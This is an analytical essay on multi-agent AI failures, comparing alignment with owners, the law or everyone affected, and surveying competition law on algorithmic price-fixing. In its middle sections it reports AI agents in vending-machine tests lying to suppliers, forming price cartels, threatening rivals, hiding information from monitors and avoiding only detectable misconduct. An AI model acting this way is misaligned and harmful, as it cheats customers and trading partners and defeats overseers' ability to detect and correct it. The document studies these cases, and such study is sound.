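Some agents in these experiments lied to suppliers or sabotaged their colleagues. Hardly any owner would want this, and better training could stop it. Other agents kept prices high or flooded a queue because it helped the people they worked for. The share of these problems that better alignment would fix therefore depends on whose interests an agent is aligned with. Researchers argued about this in 2021 while discussing a story with a much worse outcome than a price cartel.

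### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies hand their management over to software. Companies that hold back lose business, so automation spreads. The automated companies trade with one another faster than regulators can follow, and they replace their workers with robots and more software. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to prove harm in court. Eventually this "production web" uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

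Critch told several versions of the story, all with the same ending. Managers lose their jobs first in one, and engineers in another. In a third, banks keep up with the companies and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and the strict countries either relax their rules or fall behind. Critch concluded that the cause is competitive pressure, which operates whichever agents take part. He compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. In the same way, fixing one company's software might not change the outcome. Critch wanted to reduce the competitive pressure as well as build agents that care about human survival.

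The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the story works only if the companies' systems are misaligned. A company that served its shareholders would still automate, trade and grow, but it would spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, including oxygen if it ran short. An aligned chief executive that saw a disaster coming would also tell the board.

Critch answered that by then the board would have given up such conversations. Regular check-ins slow a company down, so the board tells its automated chief executive to act without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but a board that stopped alone would fall behind. Critch considered this chief executive highly aligned, since it does what the board asked. Christiano considered it clearly misaligned, because it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants.

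They were partly disagreeing about what "alignment" means. Critch treated it as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. If an agent makes the right choice 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without an error, and practically no chance of making a million. This matters less if somebody can correct the errors, but a board that has stopped checking would not notice them.

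They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth's growth rate is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is smaller, about 31%. Critch worried about an earlier stage, in which companies that care only about growth get ahead and others copy or invest in them. Other critics doubted that governments, which regulate companies for far less serious reasons, would let this continue until people died. Critch still put the chance that such a race would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more.

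Christiano accepted that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining. Another critic suggested leaving that problem to the aligned systems, which would have good reason to work out how to cooperate. This is a serious argument for putting alignment first, but the systems would still need a way to bind one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an unenforced deal, however well they designed it.

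### What would the owner have chosen?

A simple test avoids most of the argument about what "misaligned" means. Suppose an agent's owner knew everything the agent knew but could change only what her own agent did. The agent is misaligned with her if she would tell it to do something else; otherwise, the problem lies in the situation. Anna would still tell her agent to grab every table in town, because that is better for her whatever Ben's agent does.

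By this test, the beginning of Critch's story does not require misalignment, since a well-informed board with automated rivals might choose to automate faster. The ending does, because shareholders who were running out of air would want their company to spend its money on air for them, whatever other companies did. Christiano therefore seems right about the ending, and Critch about how companies could get into trouble.

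Christiano's objection depends on the shareholders losing. A cartel benefits the owners at the customers' expense, so an agent that cared only about its owner's profit would have good reason to join one. It would also have good reason to send fumes down Clara's street or to get a very good price from someone who urgently needs money. Even if his argument is right about extinction, it is little reassurance about these smaller problems.

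### Principals, the law and everyone else

An aligned agent could serve only its principal, serve its principal but refuse to break the law, or give weight to the interests of everyone it affects. The table shows what each kind of alignment would do if it worked perfectly.

| Aligned with | Collusion | Externalities | Unfair bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its principal** | Continues if the principal wants the profit | Continue | Fewer blunders, but stronger agents still win more |
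| **The law** | Open cartels stop, but much tacit collusion continues | Only illegal harms stop | Fraud and illegal discrimination stop, but hard bargains continue |
| **Everyone affected** | Stops if customers count enough | Mostly stop if agents know about the harm and can coordinate | Depends on what counts as fair |

Aligning each agent with its principal would still be an improvement. It would stop agents from exceeding their users' budgets or signing contracts that lose money. It might even stop some cartels. Many shopkeepers would not want an agent to commit a crime for them, so an agent that forms a cartel without asking may have misjudged its principal. But alignment would not prevent cartels when the principals care only about profit.

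An agent that cares about everyone would not need to be a saint. In the earlier example of 100 agents sharing a service, one more request is worth 0.95 to its sender after its own share of the delay, and costs the other 99 users 4.95 in total. If the agent gives other people's losses a weight *w*, where 1 means that they count as much as its own user's, it holds back when

4.95 × *w* > 0.95,

or when *w* is above about 0.19. Caring about strangers a fifth as much as about its own user is enough. The agent must know about the delay, however, and good intentions do not guarantee coordination. Agents that all hold back could leave a service idle.

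It also matters whom the agent cares about. When Anna and Ben own rival shops, each earns 3 if both keep prices high and 2 if both cut them. An agent that gives the other shop's profit a weight of more than one half will keep its price high whatever the other does. Two agents that care this much about each other's shops will therefore collude unless they also care about the customers.

Suppose a product costs €2 to make and three customers would pay up to €6, €5 and €3 for it. At a price of €2, all three buy and gain €8 between them. At €5, only two buy, so the sellers make €6 and the customers gain €1. The total falls from €8 to €7, so an agent that added up everyone's gains with equal weight would reject the higher price. But at €3, all three buy, the sellers make €3 and the customers gain €5. The total is €8 again, so the same agent would not object to taking €3 from the customers.

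Bargaining raises the same difficulty. The total gain to Dana and Emil from trading the bike is the same at any price they might agree on, so adding up their gains cannot determine the price. An equal split and Nash's rule can give different prices, so someone has to choose a standard of fairness. Even then, Dana might not want an agent that gives some of her gain to Emil.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

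Aligning agents with the law requires less agreement about values. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They worry most about governments using them, because human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders and henchmen would not. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments use agents, they should check that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

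Under the proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents, much as it came to treat companies as legal persons. It would also require developers, at least for high-stakes uses, to build agents that rigorously follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as a supplement to holding developers and users liable for harm. Liability may do little to restrain governments and their staff, who are often legally immune from such claims.

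Older proposals for making machines follow the law involved translating statutes into computer code, which works badly for vague words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can instead read the law as written, look up cases, keep track of changes and ask a lawyer when a case is hard. This answers much of the worry that machines are unable to follow vague laws, but an agent may still read the rules in its own favour. Andon Labs reports that before Opus 4.8 accepted a price-fixing deal in the vending-machine tests, it described the deal in its reasoning as "tacit price coordination", although the sellers were arranging it by message.

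Developers would also have to decide which laws agents must follow. In *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe says an agent need only follow a defined set of rules, not every law. A critic replied that an agent which follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This may be true of an agent that cares about everyone, but an agent that serves one seller has no reason to obey a law that costs the seller money, even if the law is obviously good for customers.

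For the problems discussed here, the more serious limit of law-following agents is that much harm is legal. Such an agent could match a rival's prices without an agreement, send thousands of requests to a service whose terms allow it, or drive a hard bargain with someone desperate. Critch's automated companies might not break competition law, since their prices are low and US courts mainly ask whether consumers are worse off. How much law-following helps therefore depends on how good the law is, though legislators could improve the law without waiting for developers to agree on ethics.

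It may also be hard to make AI agents keep following the law. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) sees a precedent for the legal side of the proposal in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that lack legal personality, but she is more doubtful that developers can durably build legal compliance into a model. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes law-following agents only as "plausibly desirable".

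### What changed between Claude models

The vending-machine tests provide some evidence about whether training can produce scruples. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting agents that might exploit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so the company left that training out for the new model.

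Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and divided up markets in the arena, though less often than earlier models. It no longer lied about paying refunds or used its control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs published these findings on the same day as the system card, which reports that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the earlier misconduct in Vending-Bench 2, the version of the test in which the model has no rivals to form a cartel with. Anderson's claim that the lying, cartels and threats "disappeared" goes further than either source.

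Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the system card does not describe how the company separated the effect of this training from other differences between the two models. Claude Fable 5, released less than two weeks later, went back to fixing prices more often. Andon Labs suggests that models adopt bad behaviour when training rewards it, and then find ways to excuse it. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it, yet it lied and formed cartels. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided what was easy to detect rather than what was most harmful.

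If this is right, catching more bad behaviour in training may not be enough. Anderson warns that adding another AI model to look for misconduct can teach agents to hide it if the misconduct still earns high rewards. Removing the reward is better, but it means finding every training exercise that rewards misconduct. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove such exercises, and called the work "unsettled science".

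An agent's reason for refusing also matters. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 seemed to fear the consequences when it declined to do something unethical. Such an agent may behave well only while it expects to be watched. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to be strongly motivated to obey the law itself.

### The price of removing business training

Opus 4.8 also did much worse at business. Anthropic's system card gives these final bank balances for two settings that control how much the model reasons:

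| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Anthropic blames the fall on Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs' figures support this. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

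But the 73% gap is a poor measure of what honesty costs, because paying scammers is a mistake rather than a scruple, and some of Opus 4.8's other mistakes had even less to do with ethics. It often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. At maximum effort, it used about five times as much reasoning text as at high effort. Andon Labs thinks this filled the model's working memory faster, so it had to condense its records more than twice as often and forgot more. This could explain why extra effort hurt Opus 4.8 but helped Opus 4.7.

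The harder problem is that the same training seems to have taught a model both to resist exploitation and to exploit others. An agent that trusts everyone would represent Dana or Emil badly, so developers can't leave this training out permanently. Anthropic said in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. In the September games, Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion and the sellers ended the year with more money than those in July, which suggests that this is possible. Some of the skill can come from outside the model. In Project Vend, where Claude runs real shops, Anthropic found that changes to the set-up, including software for keeping track of customers, seemed to improve the business without any need to make Claude more ruthless.

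### Would anyone buy a scrupulous agent?

Even if developers can build an honest and capable agent, buyers may prefer a less honest one. In the shared service, every user suffers the same delay, but only those whose agents send an extra request gain 1. The user of a considerate agent therefore always ends up 1 worse off than a neighbour with a selfish agent. This makes choosing an agent another prisoner's dilemma, because each user has a reason to choose a selfish agent even though each ends up with 0 if all 100 agents are considerate and −4 if all are selfish.

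How quickly this matters depends on how much less scrupulous agents earn. Suppose that 90% of sellers start with scrupulous agents, which earn 5% less than the others, and that sellers copy success, so the ratio of scrupulous to unscrupulous agents falls by 5% every time sellers reconsider their choice. Scrupulous agents become a minority after 43 rounds. If they earn 27% less, like Opus 4.8 at high effort, this takes seven rounds. Christiano's point about savings applies here too, since small costs take a long time to change who dominates. But a company can change its software every few months, so 43 rounds might take about ten years, and seven less than two.

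The problem is less clear for collusion, because a seller who refuses to join a cartel can undercut it. In Andon Labs' June games, GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Fable 5 without joining a cartel, so selection can favour honest sellers when cartels are weak. When a cartel holds, the owner of a colluding agent does better. In the two-shop example, each shop earns 3 if both keep prices high, but only 2 if one refuses and both end up cutting prices.

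The reference page *Andon Labs* describes a version of the arena, used with Claude Mythos Preview, whose instructions explicitly threatened to shut down agents that made too little profit. A model that forms a cartel under such a threat may behave better when working for an ordinary shopkeeper. But a firm under heavy competition could easily write similar instructions, and would have a reason to switch models if its model refused to follow them.

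There is little evidence about what buyers do. Willison (2026) cites billing data from the payments company Ramp, whose index covers 70,000 businesses. In July 2026, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models and Opus 4.7 for only 1.7%. Customers clearly did not abandon Opus 4.8, the more scrupulous model, even though it was bad at running a vending machine. But it was also newer and better at nearly everything else Anthropic tested, and most of these customers probably weren't using it to set prices, so the figures don't show what a retailer would choose if one agent made more money by colluding.

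An enforceable rule that bound everyone would remove the advantage of choosing a selfish agent. Users of a shared service would have good reason to support one, since each would be better off if all the agents limited their use. Sellers who profit from high prices would not, so pressure for a rule against collusion has to come from customers or the authorities. The requirement O'Keefe and colleagues propose would bind all developers, but they argue for it mainly in high-stakes settings, which might not include a shop's pricing agent. It would also be hard to enforce for models that anyone can download, because a user could retrain one to remove its ethical constraints.

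## Which kinds of collusion between agents does competition law reach?

Almost every market economy already bans cartels. These bans cover firms that agree on prices, but generally not firms that keep prices high without an agreement because each is watching the others. Two pairs of agents can therefore charge the same high price but be in very different legal positions, depending on how they arrived at it.

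### Why the law looks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts require proof of an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. The UK has nearly the same rule in Chapter I of its Competition Act 1998. A concerted practice is easier to prove than an agreement. If one firm privately tells a rival what it plans to charge, and the rival receives this information without objecting, that can be enough even though neither has promised anything.

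Suppose a petrol station raises its price from €1.60 to €1.70 at breakfast, and the station across the road follows by lunchtime. This is lawful in all three places, but it would be illegal in each of them if the owners had arranged the increases by phone, even though drivers would pay the same.

American judges sometimes call an agreement "tacit", meaning that firms have committed themselves to a common plan without putting it into words. Economists use "tacit collusion" for conduct that needs no such commitment, which judges usually call "conscious parallelism".

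The law leaves tacit collusion alone partly because sellers can't help noticing one another's prices. A petrol station that matches its neighbour's price cut is competing, and a ban on matching would prohibit that too. Courts also don't know what to order a seller to do instead. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that courts tolerate such pricing because a workable order against it is nearly impossible to devise, not because it is desirable. Judge Richard Posner argued similarly in a 2015 case about text message prices that if sellers could not charge the most profitable price, they might have to prove that their prices only just covered their costs, and judges would become price regulators. In 1969, however, Posner had argued that the law should treat tacit collusion as a form of agreement.

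The gap also seemed small when people set prices, because human sellers rarely manage to collude without talking unless there are very few of them. Software that reprices within minutes weakens this reason but not the other two.

Cartels seldom leave a written contract, so courts often have to infer the agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices in Atlantic City, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that customers must show that the sellers behaved alike and also show "plus factors". These include a motive to collude, behaviour that would make no sense for a seller acting alone, and signs that the sellers exchanged assurances. When there are only a few sellers, the first two factors prove little, because each seller may avoid cutting its price for fear that the others would follow.

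The table gives the rough position for four ways in which sellers' agents might reach a high price.

| How the price comes about | Is it illegal? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| People agree and use software to carry it out | Yes | Settled |
| Rivals use the same pricing vendor | Often, if the vendor pools their private data | Courts are still drawing the line |
| Agents message each other and agree on a price | Probably | Apparently untested |
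| Agents match public prices without contact | Generally not | Settled law, disputed policy |

### People who agree and leave the rest to software

In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two companies selling posters on Amazon had agreed not to undercut each other. According to Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026), a law firm alert, the companies set their repricing software to undercut every rival except each other, and staff emailed to complain when it malfunctioned. In 2015 the US Justice Department brought a similar case against David Topkins, who pleaded guilty to fixing poster prices using pricing algorithms.

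Authorities have to prove only that the people agreed, and the software's settings can help prove it. The firms are liable for the cartel, and the people involved can be too. In the UK, a firm risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, and individuals risk disqualification as directors or a criminal conviction. The CMA, the UK regulator, calls this conduct "unambiguously illegal" in *AI and collusion* (2026), a blog post setting out its views.

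Replacing the repricing software with an AI agent would change nothing. But an instruction not to undercut a rival does not by itself prove an agreement. A shopkeeper who fears a price war might decide on her own to have her agent match the shop next door and never go lower, which would not break cartel law.

### Rivals that share a pricing vendor

When competitors take prices from one vendor, lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel. The vendor is the hub, and its contracts with the sellers, which are usually lawful, are the spokes. If the sellers also agree among themselves, their agreement is the rim, and the arrangement becomes price-fixing, which American courts condemn "per se", meaning without asking whether it had benefits.

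Two American appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about the same hotel software, sold by Cendyn. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, decided in August 2025, guests complained about room prices on the Las Vegas Strip. On appeal, they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations, and challenged only each hotel's separate contract with Cendyn. The court upheld the dismissal because these contracts did not stop any hotel from competing on price. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels what guests want, which leaves each hotel better informed but still with an incentive to take guests from the others. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

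The Atlantic City guests alleged more, saying that six casino-hotels continuously sent Cendyn their private room prices and occupancy, that the software used each hotel's data in advising its rivals, and that all the hotels knew this. They also alleged that the hotels accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. A lower court dismissed the case for lack of a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves, but the Third Circuit revived it on 29 July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), another law firm's note, describes this as the first federal appeals court ruling to let such a claim proceed.

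Some of the guests' evidence is weaker than it sounds. They alleged that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 at prices 25% higher. That means about 19% more room revenue, and a hotel that earns more from fewer guests may have found a better price. US consumer prices also rose by about 14% over those years, so the real price increase was closer to 9%. The judges were more persuaded by the fact that an empty room also means fewer gamblers in the casino, so a casino-hotel with falling occupancy should be unusually keen to cut its room prices. They could think of no reason except collusion for the hotels to keep prices high.

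The Las Vegas judges had considered a similar shift, from filling rooms to charging more for them, and saw nothing suspicious in a firm trying to maximise its profit. Both views make sense given what each court had to assume. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another and never alleged that Cendyn pooled private data, which the judges noted might have changed their analysis. The Atlantic City case was at an early stage, so the court had to accept allegations that the guests have yet to prove. The hotels could still show that the software never used one hotel's data to advise another.

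The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims tend to survive if competitors gave the vendor private, sensitive data that it pooled to recommend prices, and to fail otherwise. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the rulings might still conflict in a way that interests the Supreme Court. If the hotel guests win, they can collect three times their overcharge from any member of the conspiracy, even for a room that another member sold.

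The hotels' freedom to override Cendyn's recommendations doesn't protect them if they agreed to follow the advice. American law treats prices as fixed once competitors agree on them, even if some later charge different prices. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outside company binding control of its prices. That question will matter more as firms use agents that set prices themselves instead of advising a manager.

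### RealPage and the landlords

The best-known American case ended in a settlement, so it produced no ruling on what the law prohibits. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents. It alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases and received recommendations that drew on one another's data. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), filed with the court that November, the settlement aims to keep competitively sensitive information out of rent-setting.

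RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, and to stop training its models on data from current leases. It must also redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Its models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state, and a court-appointed monitor checks that it complies. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the court approved the deal in May 2026. The court has also approved settlements with two large landlords in the same case, Greystar and LivCor.

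The deal still lets RealPage advise competing landlords using public data. One critic quoted by Common Dreams called it a "sham" because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". That is true if the landlords have agreed to follow the recommendations, but without such an agreement most American courts would currently find nothing illegal.

A federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C., can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and the landlords, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The attorneys general can't claim damages for their residents, because private settlements with renters already cover those.

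### Shared vendors in Europe

European law can reach collusion through a shared system with less evidence that its users agreed with one another. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking platform told travel agencies through the platform that it would cap their online discounts, and the software then applied the cap. The EU's Court of Justice held that an authority may presume that an agency took part in a concerted practice if it knew of the message and did not distance itself. Proof that the operator sent the message does not by itself show that an agency knew of it. An agency can rebut the presumption by showing that it objected publicly, reported the message or systematically gave larger discounts.

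The vendor can be liable too, even though it sells nothing in the market concerned. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings and collected data for cartels of chemical producers.

In Europe, sharing sensitive information can break the law without any agreement on price. The CMA advises firms to ensure that rivals' confidential data does not influence the prices their software recommends, even if the firms never see that data. On 24 February 2026, according to Goodwin, the CMA opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared such information through a hotel data tool. The agency added that such tools can also lower costs and increase competition. Opening an investigation does not mean that it has found a breach. In the United States, exchanging information is not automatically illegal, though it can help prove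 a price-fixing agreement.

None of this clearly covers the shared language model in Cao and Hu's theory. Two sellers who separately ask the same model for advice have not agreed on anything, and the model may have no private data from either. If the provider retrained the model on both sellers' results, as the theory assumes, their situation would be closer to that of the Atlantic City hotels, particularly if they knew about the retraining. The CMA warns that a firm may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information.

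### Agents that agree on a price by message

In one of Andon Labs' vending-machine games, three agents agreed by message not to sell drinks below $2.15. The same agreement between three shop owners by email would be a clear example of a cartel. GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the others, but a price-fixing agreement is illegal even if a party breaks it at once.

The agents' agreement would be unusually easy to prove if the firms kept the agents' messages, but it is harder to say whether the owners agreed to anything. American courts look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". If nobody at either firm knew about the messages, a defence lawyer would argue that there was no meeting of minds.

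This defence would probably fail in a civil case. Companies are already liable when employees fix prices without their knowledge. In 1972, an American court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction under the Sherman Act because a purchasing agent had joined a boycott of suppliers, even though his superiors had told him not to. An owner who lets an AI agent set her prices gains from its deals much as she would from an employee's. But a court might treat the agent as a tool rather than an employee, and hold the owner liable only for what she intended or should have prevented. American contract law offers some support for treating owners more strictly than that. Statutes in most states let two programs form a binding contract even if no person knew of the terms.

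The EU has gone further towards answering the question. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant under the firm's direction, so the firm can't escape liability by blaming the algorithm. The Court of Justice's 2016 *VM Remonts* judgment would help with agents run by an outside company. A consultant had used one client's bid for a public contract to prepare competing bids for two other clients. The court held that a client is liable if it directed the consultant, knew of the plan to collude and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk. After the experiments published in 2026, a firm that told an agent only to maximise profit and let it email competitors would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a cartel.

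Criminal punishment is less likely, because American prosecutors must normally prove intent. An owner who read the agent's messages and let it continue would be much more likely to be punished than one who never read them. This gives owners a perverse incentive not to check, unless courts treat failing to check as negligence or as acceptance of the risk.

An offer to collude is harder for competition law to reach if nobody accepts it. In the June games, Fable 5 sent invitations that GPT-5.5 never accepted. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so it does not cover an invitation alone. The US Federal Trade Commission has used its wider power over "unfair methods of competition" against human executives who invited rivals to collude, and might use it here too.

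### Agents that match public prices

American law generally allows sellers to match public prices, as the agents in Anthropic's experiment did once they could no longer message each other. In *Gibson*, the Ninth Circuit repeated that even deliberately similar behaviour is lawful if it results from watching competitors. Goodwin reaches the same conclusion about Article 101 when AI systems arrive at high prices without human agreement or awareness. Customers could not hold anyone liable for the high price without proving some contact or shared commitment. The German petrol stations whose margins rose by 28% may well have broken no cartel rule if they used separate programs that only monitored each other.

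Competition law can still apply when competitors communicate through prices or bids instead of words. In the early 1990s, the Justice Department accused American airlines of negotiating through a shared fare database, without executives having to speak to each other. An airline would post a higher fare with a future starting date, wait for its rivals to respond, and then confirm or withdraw it. A few years later, some bidders in auctions of radio licences put code numbers in the last digits of their bids to warn rivals away from particular licences. These cases show how far prosecutors were willing to go, but the airlines and the bidders settled, so they don't establish what a court would have decided. An agent that briefly posted $9.99 to invite others to follow could raise the same issue.

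Agents might also hide messages in harmless-looking text. The CMA cites an experiment in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather. Sellers whose agents did this would be communicating in secret, so the ordinary rules on agreements and concerted practices could apply, though the communication would be hard to prove.

In the UK, the CMA can investigate a whole market and order changes to restore competition without showing that the firms reached any agreement or understanding. Because such an investigation aims to fix the market rather than establish wrongdoing, it suits tacit collusion better than a cartel case does, but it doesn't compensate customers for what they have already paid.

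### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, amended the state's competition statute. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by at least two persons that draws on competitors' data, even public data, to influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it forbids coercing another person to adopt the price the algorithm recommends.

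The ban on coercion is the larger change because it does not depend on an agreement among the sellers, but the statute does not define coercion. In the Atlantic City case, the guests alleged that Cendyn required hotels to get special permission to override its prices and scored them on how often they overrode them. A California court would have to decide whether that is coercion or only an inconvenience.

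AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case. A complaint must make an agreement plausible, but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. This would help customers who suspect a cartel but can't see inside the software. The law does not make tacit collusion illegal. Two sellers with different programs have no common algorithm, and even two sellers with the same one do not violate the law if there was no agreement or coercion.

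New York went further, but only for housing. Its law took effect on 15 December 2025 and targets services that combine data from several landlords to recommend rents or other lease terms. It covers public as well as private data, according to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such advice counts as having made an illegal agreement, so the state does not need to prove that the landlords agreed with one another. The law could therefore reach landlords who never spoke to one another and merely used the same service. It probably does not reach landlords who each run their own program and match advertised rents, though a court might read its description of collecting and processing rents broadly enough to include some of them.

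RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it punishes advice. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the company calls it the "Rent Advice Statute". Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge has temporarily blocked enforcement of part of the law, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in its claim that the law regulates constitutionally protected speech. New York's attorney general has asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request.

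The word "marginally" suggests that the question is close. The free-speech argument should also be weaker when an agent sets the rent itself, because no landlord receives advice and decides whether to follow it. If courts accept that distinction, autonomous pricing may be easier for states to regulate than pricing recommendations.

### Should tacit collusion by software be illegal?

One argument for banning tacit collusion is that customers lose as much from a high price when two programs reach it without communicating as when two managers agree on it by phone. Software may also make such prices more common. Leaving tacit collusion legal does little harm when it involves three neighbouring petrol stations, but could do much more if software lets dozens of online sellers keep prices high.

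A court can't observe whether a manager would punish a price cut, so the law has to look for communication. The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that software removes this obstacle, because a program contains its pricing strategy and an authority can run it to see how it responds. He therefore proposed prohibiting certain kinds of pricing algorithm, such as those that reward high prices and punish cuts. Sellers would have to avoid programs that failed the test, but they would not have to guess which prices were legal.

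Calvano and colleagues' learning programs, which punished price cuts, would be good candidates for such a ban. It would be harder to apply to language models, because honest competitors respond to price cuts too. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, if a rival cut its price from 1.69 to 1.59, a seller that cared only about profit in the current period would lower its own price by roughly 4 cents, from about 1.57. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents responded to a cut of that size by at most about 2 cents, even in the long run. A test for strong reactions would therefore flag the honest seller and pass GPT-4, despite its high prices. A better test would have to check whether the agent punishes a rival more than current profit alone would justify, and whether prices later return to their old level. Even that test would miss the sellers in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' proof, who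 keep prices high without any threats.

A law could instead forbid the high price itself, but courts would then face Breyer's and Posner's problem. Competitive prices are easy to calculate in a simulation because the researchers write the demand equation. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the competitive price is 1.47. It depends partly on a number in the equation that measures how much customers care about differences between the products other than price. If a court's estimate of that number were 20% too low, it would put the competitive price at 1.39, and if 20% too high, at 1.55. A seller charging 1.50 would be above the competitive price on the first estimate but below it on the second. The programs that charged 1.78 would be above it on either estimate, so a rule limited to extreme cases might work. The competitive price is harder to estimate in real markets, though, because costs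 and demand change and nobody knows the true equation.

Some proposals restrict how software can respond instead of naming a price. Legislators could stop programs from using rivals' prices, or limit how often sellers change their own. Brown and MacKay, who studied online sellers of allergy medicines, have discussed both ideas. A program that can't use rivals' prices can't punish a price cut, but it also can't undercut rivals or match their discounts. Even if sellers could reprice only once a month, up to 54 of them could sustain a high price in the earlier model of a price war. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also delay price cuts after costs fall. A rule can instead limit only price increases. Since 2011, Austria has limited how often petrol stations may raise their prices, but it lets them cut prices at any time.

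Opponents of new rules also doubt that the harm is great enough to justify them. The CMA describes research on algorithmic collusion as an early field with "no overall consensus". Better software can also make collusion harder. The Third Circuit cites a study by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, which found that more accurate demand forecasts increase a firm's temptation to undercut when customers are willing to pay a lot. A small shop that buys an ordinary repricing program has no practical way to find out how it will behave against every other program, so heavy penalties for tacit collusion could deter the shop from using a useful tool.

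That last objection is strong against fines and damages but weaker against orders that only govern future conduct. RealPage's settlement requires it to redesign features that restricted rent cuts, and nobody had to tell landlords the correct rent. A similar order could require a seller to retrain or replace an agent that had learned to punish discounts. But the RealPage case was about shared private data, and the company agreed to the terms to settle it. If sellers use separate programs and have no contact, an American court would first need a law that allowed it to intervene.

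## Can courts make someone pay for harm done by many agents?

Competition law does not help someone whose website crashes under agents' requests or whose data agents expose. That person has to seek compensation under ordinary liability law, which applies even without an agreement among the wrongdoers. The claim still needs a person or firm that the law holds responsible, and usually proof that this party's conduct caused the loss. Both are harder to establish when the harm comes from many agents.

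### How the threat of paying changes behaviour

Liability makes the firm that caused an externality pay for it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In the best-known test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case, reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the size of the harm multiplied by how much the precaution lowers the harm's probability. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

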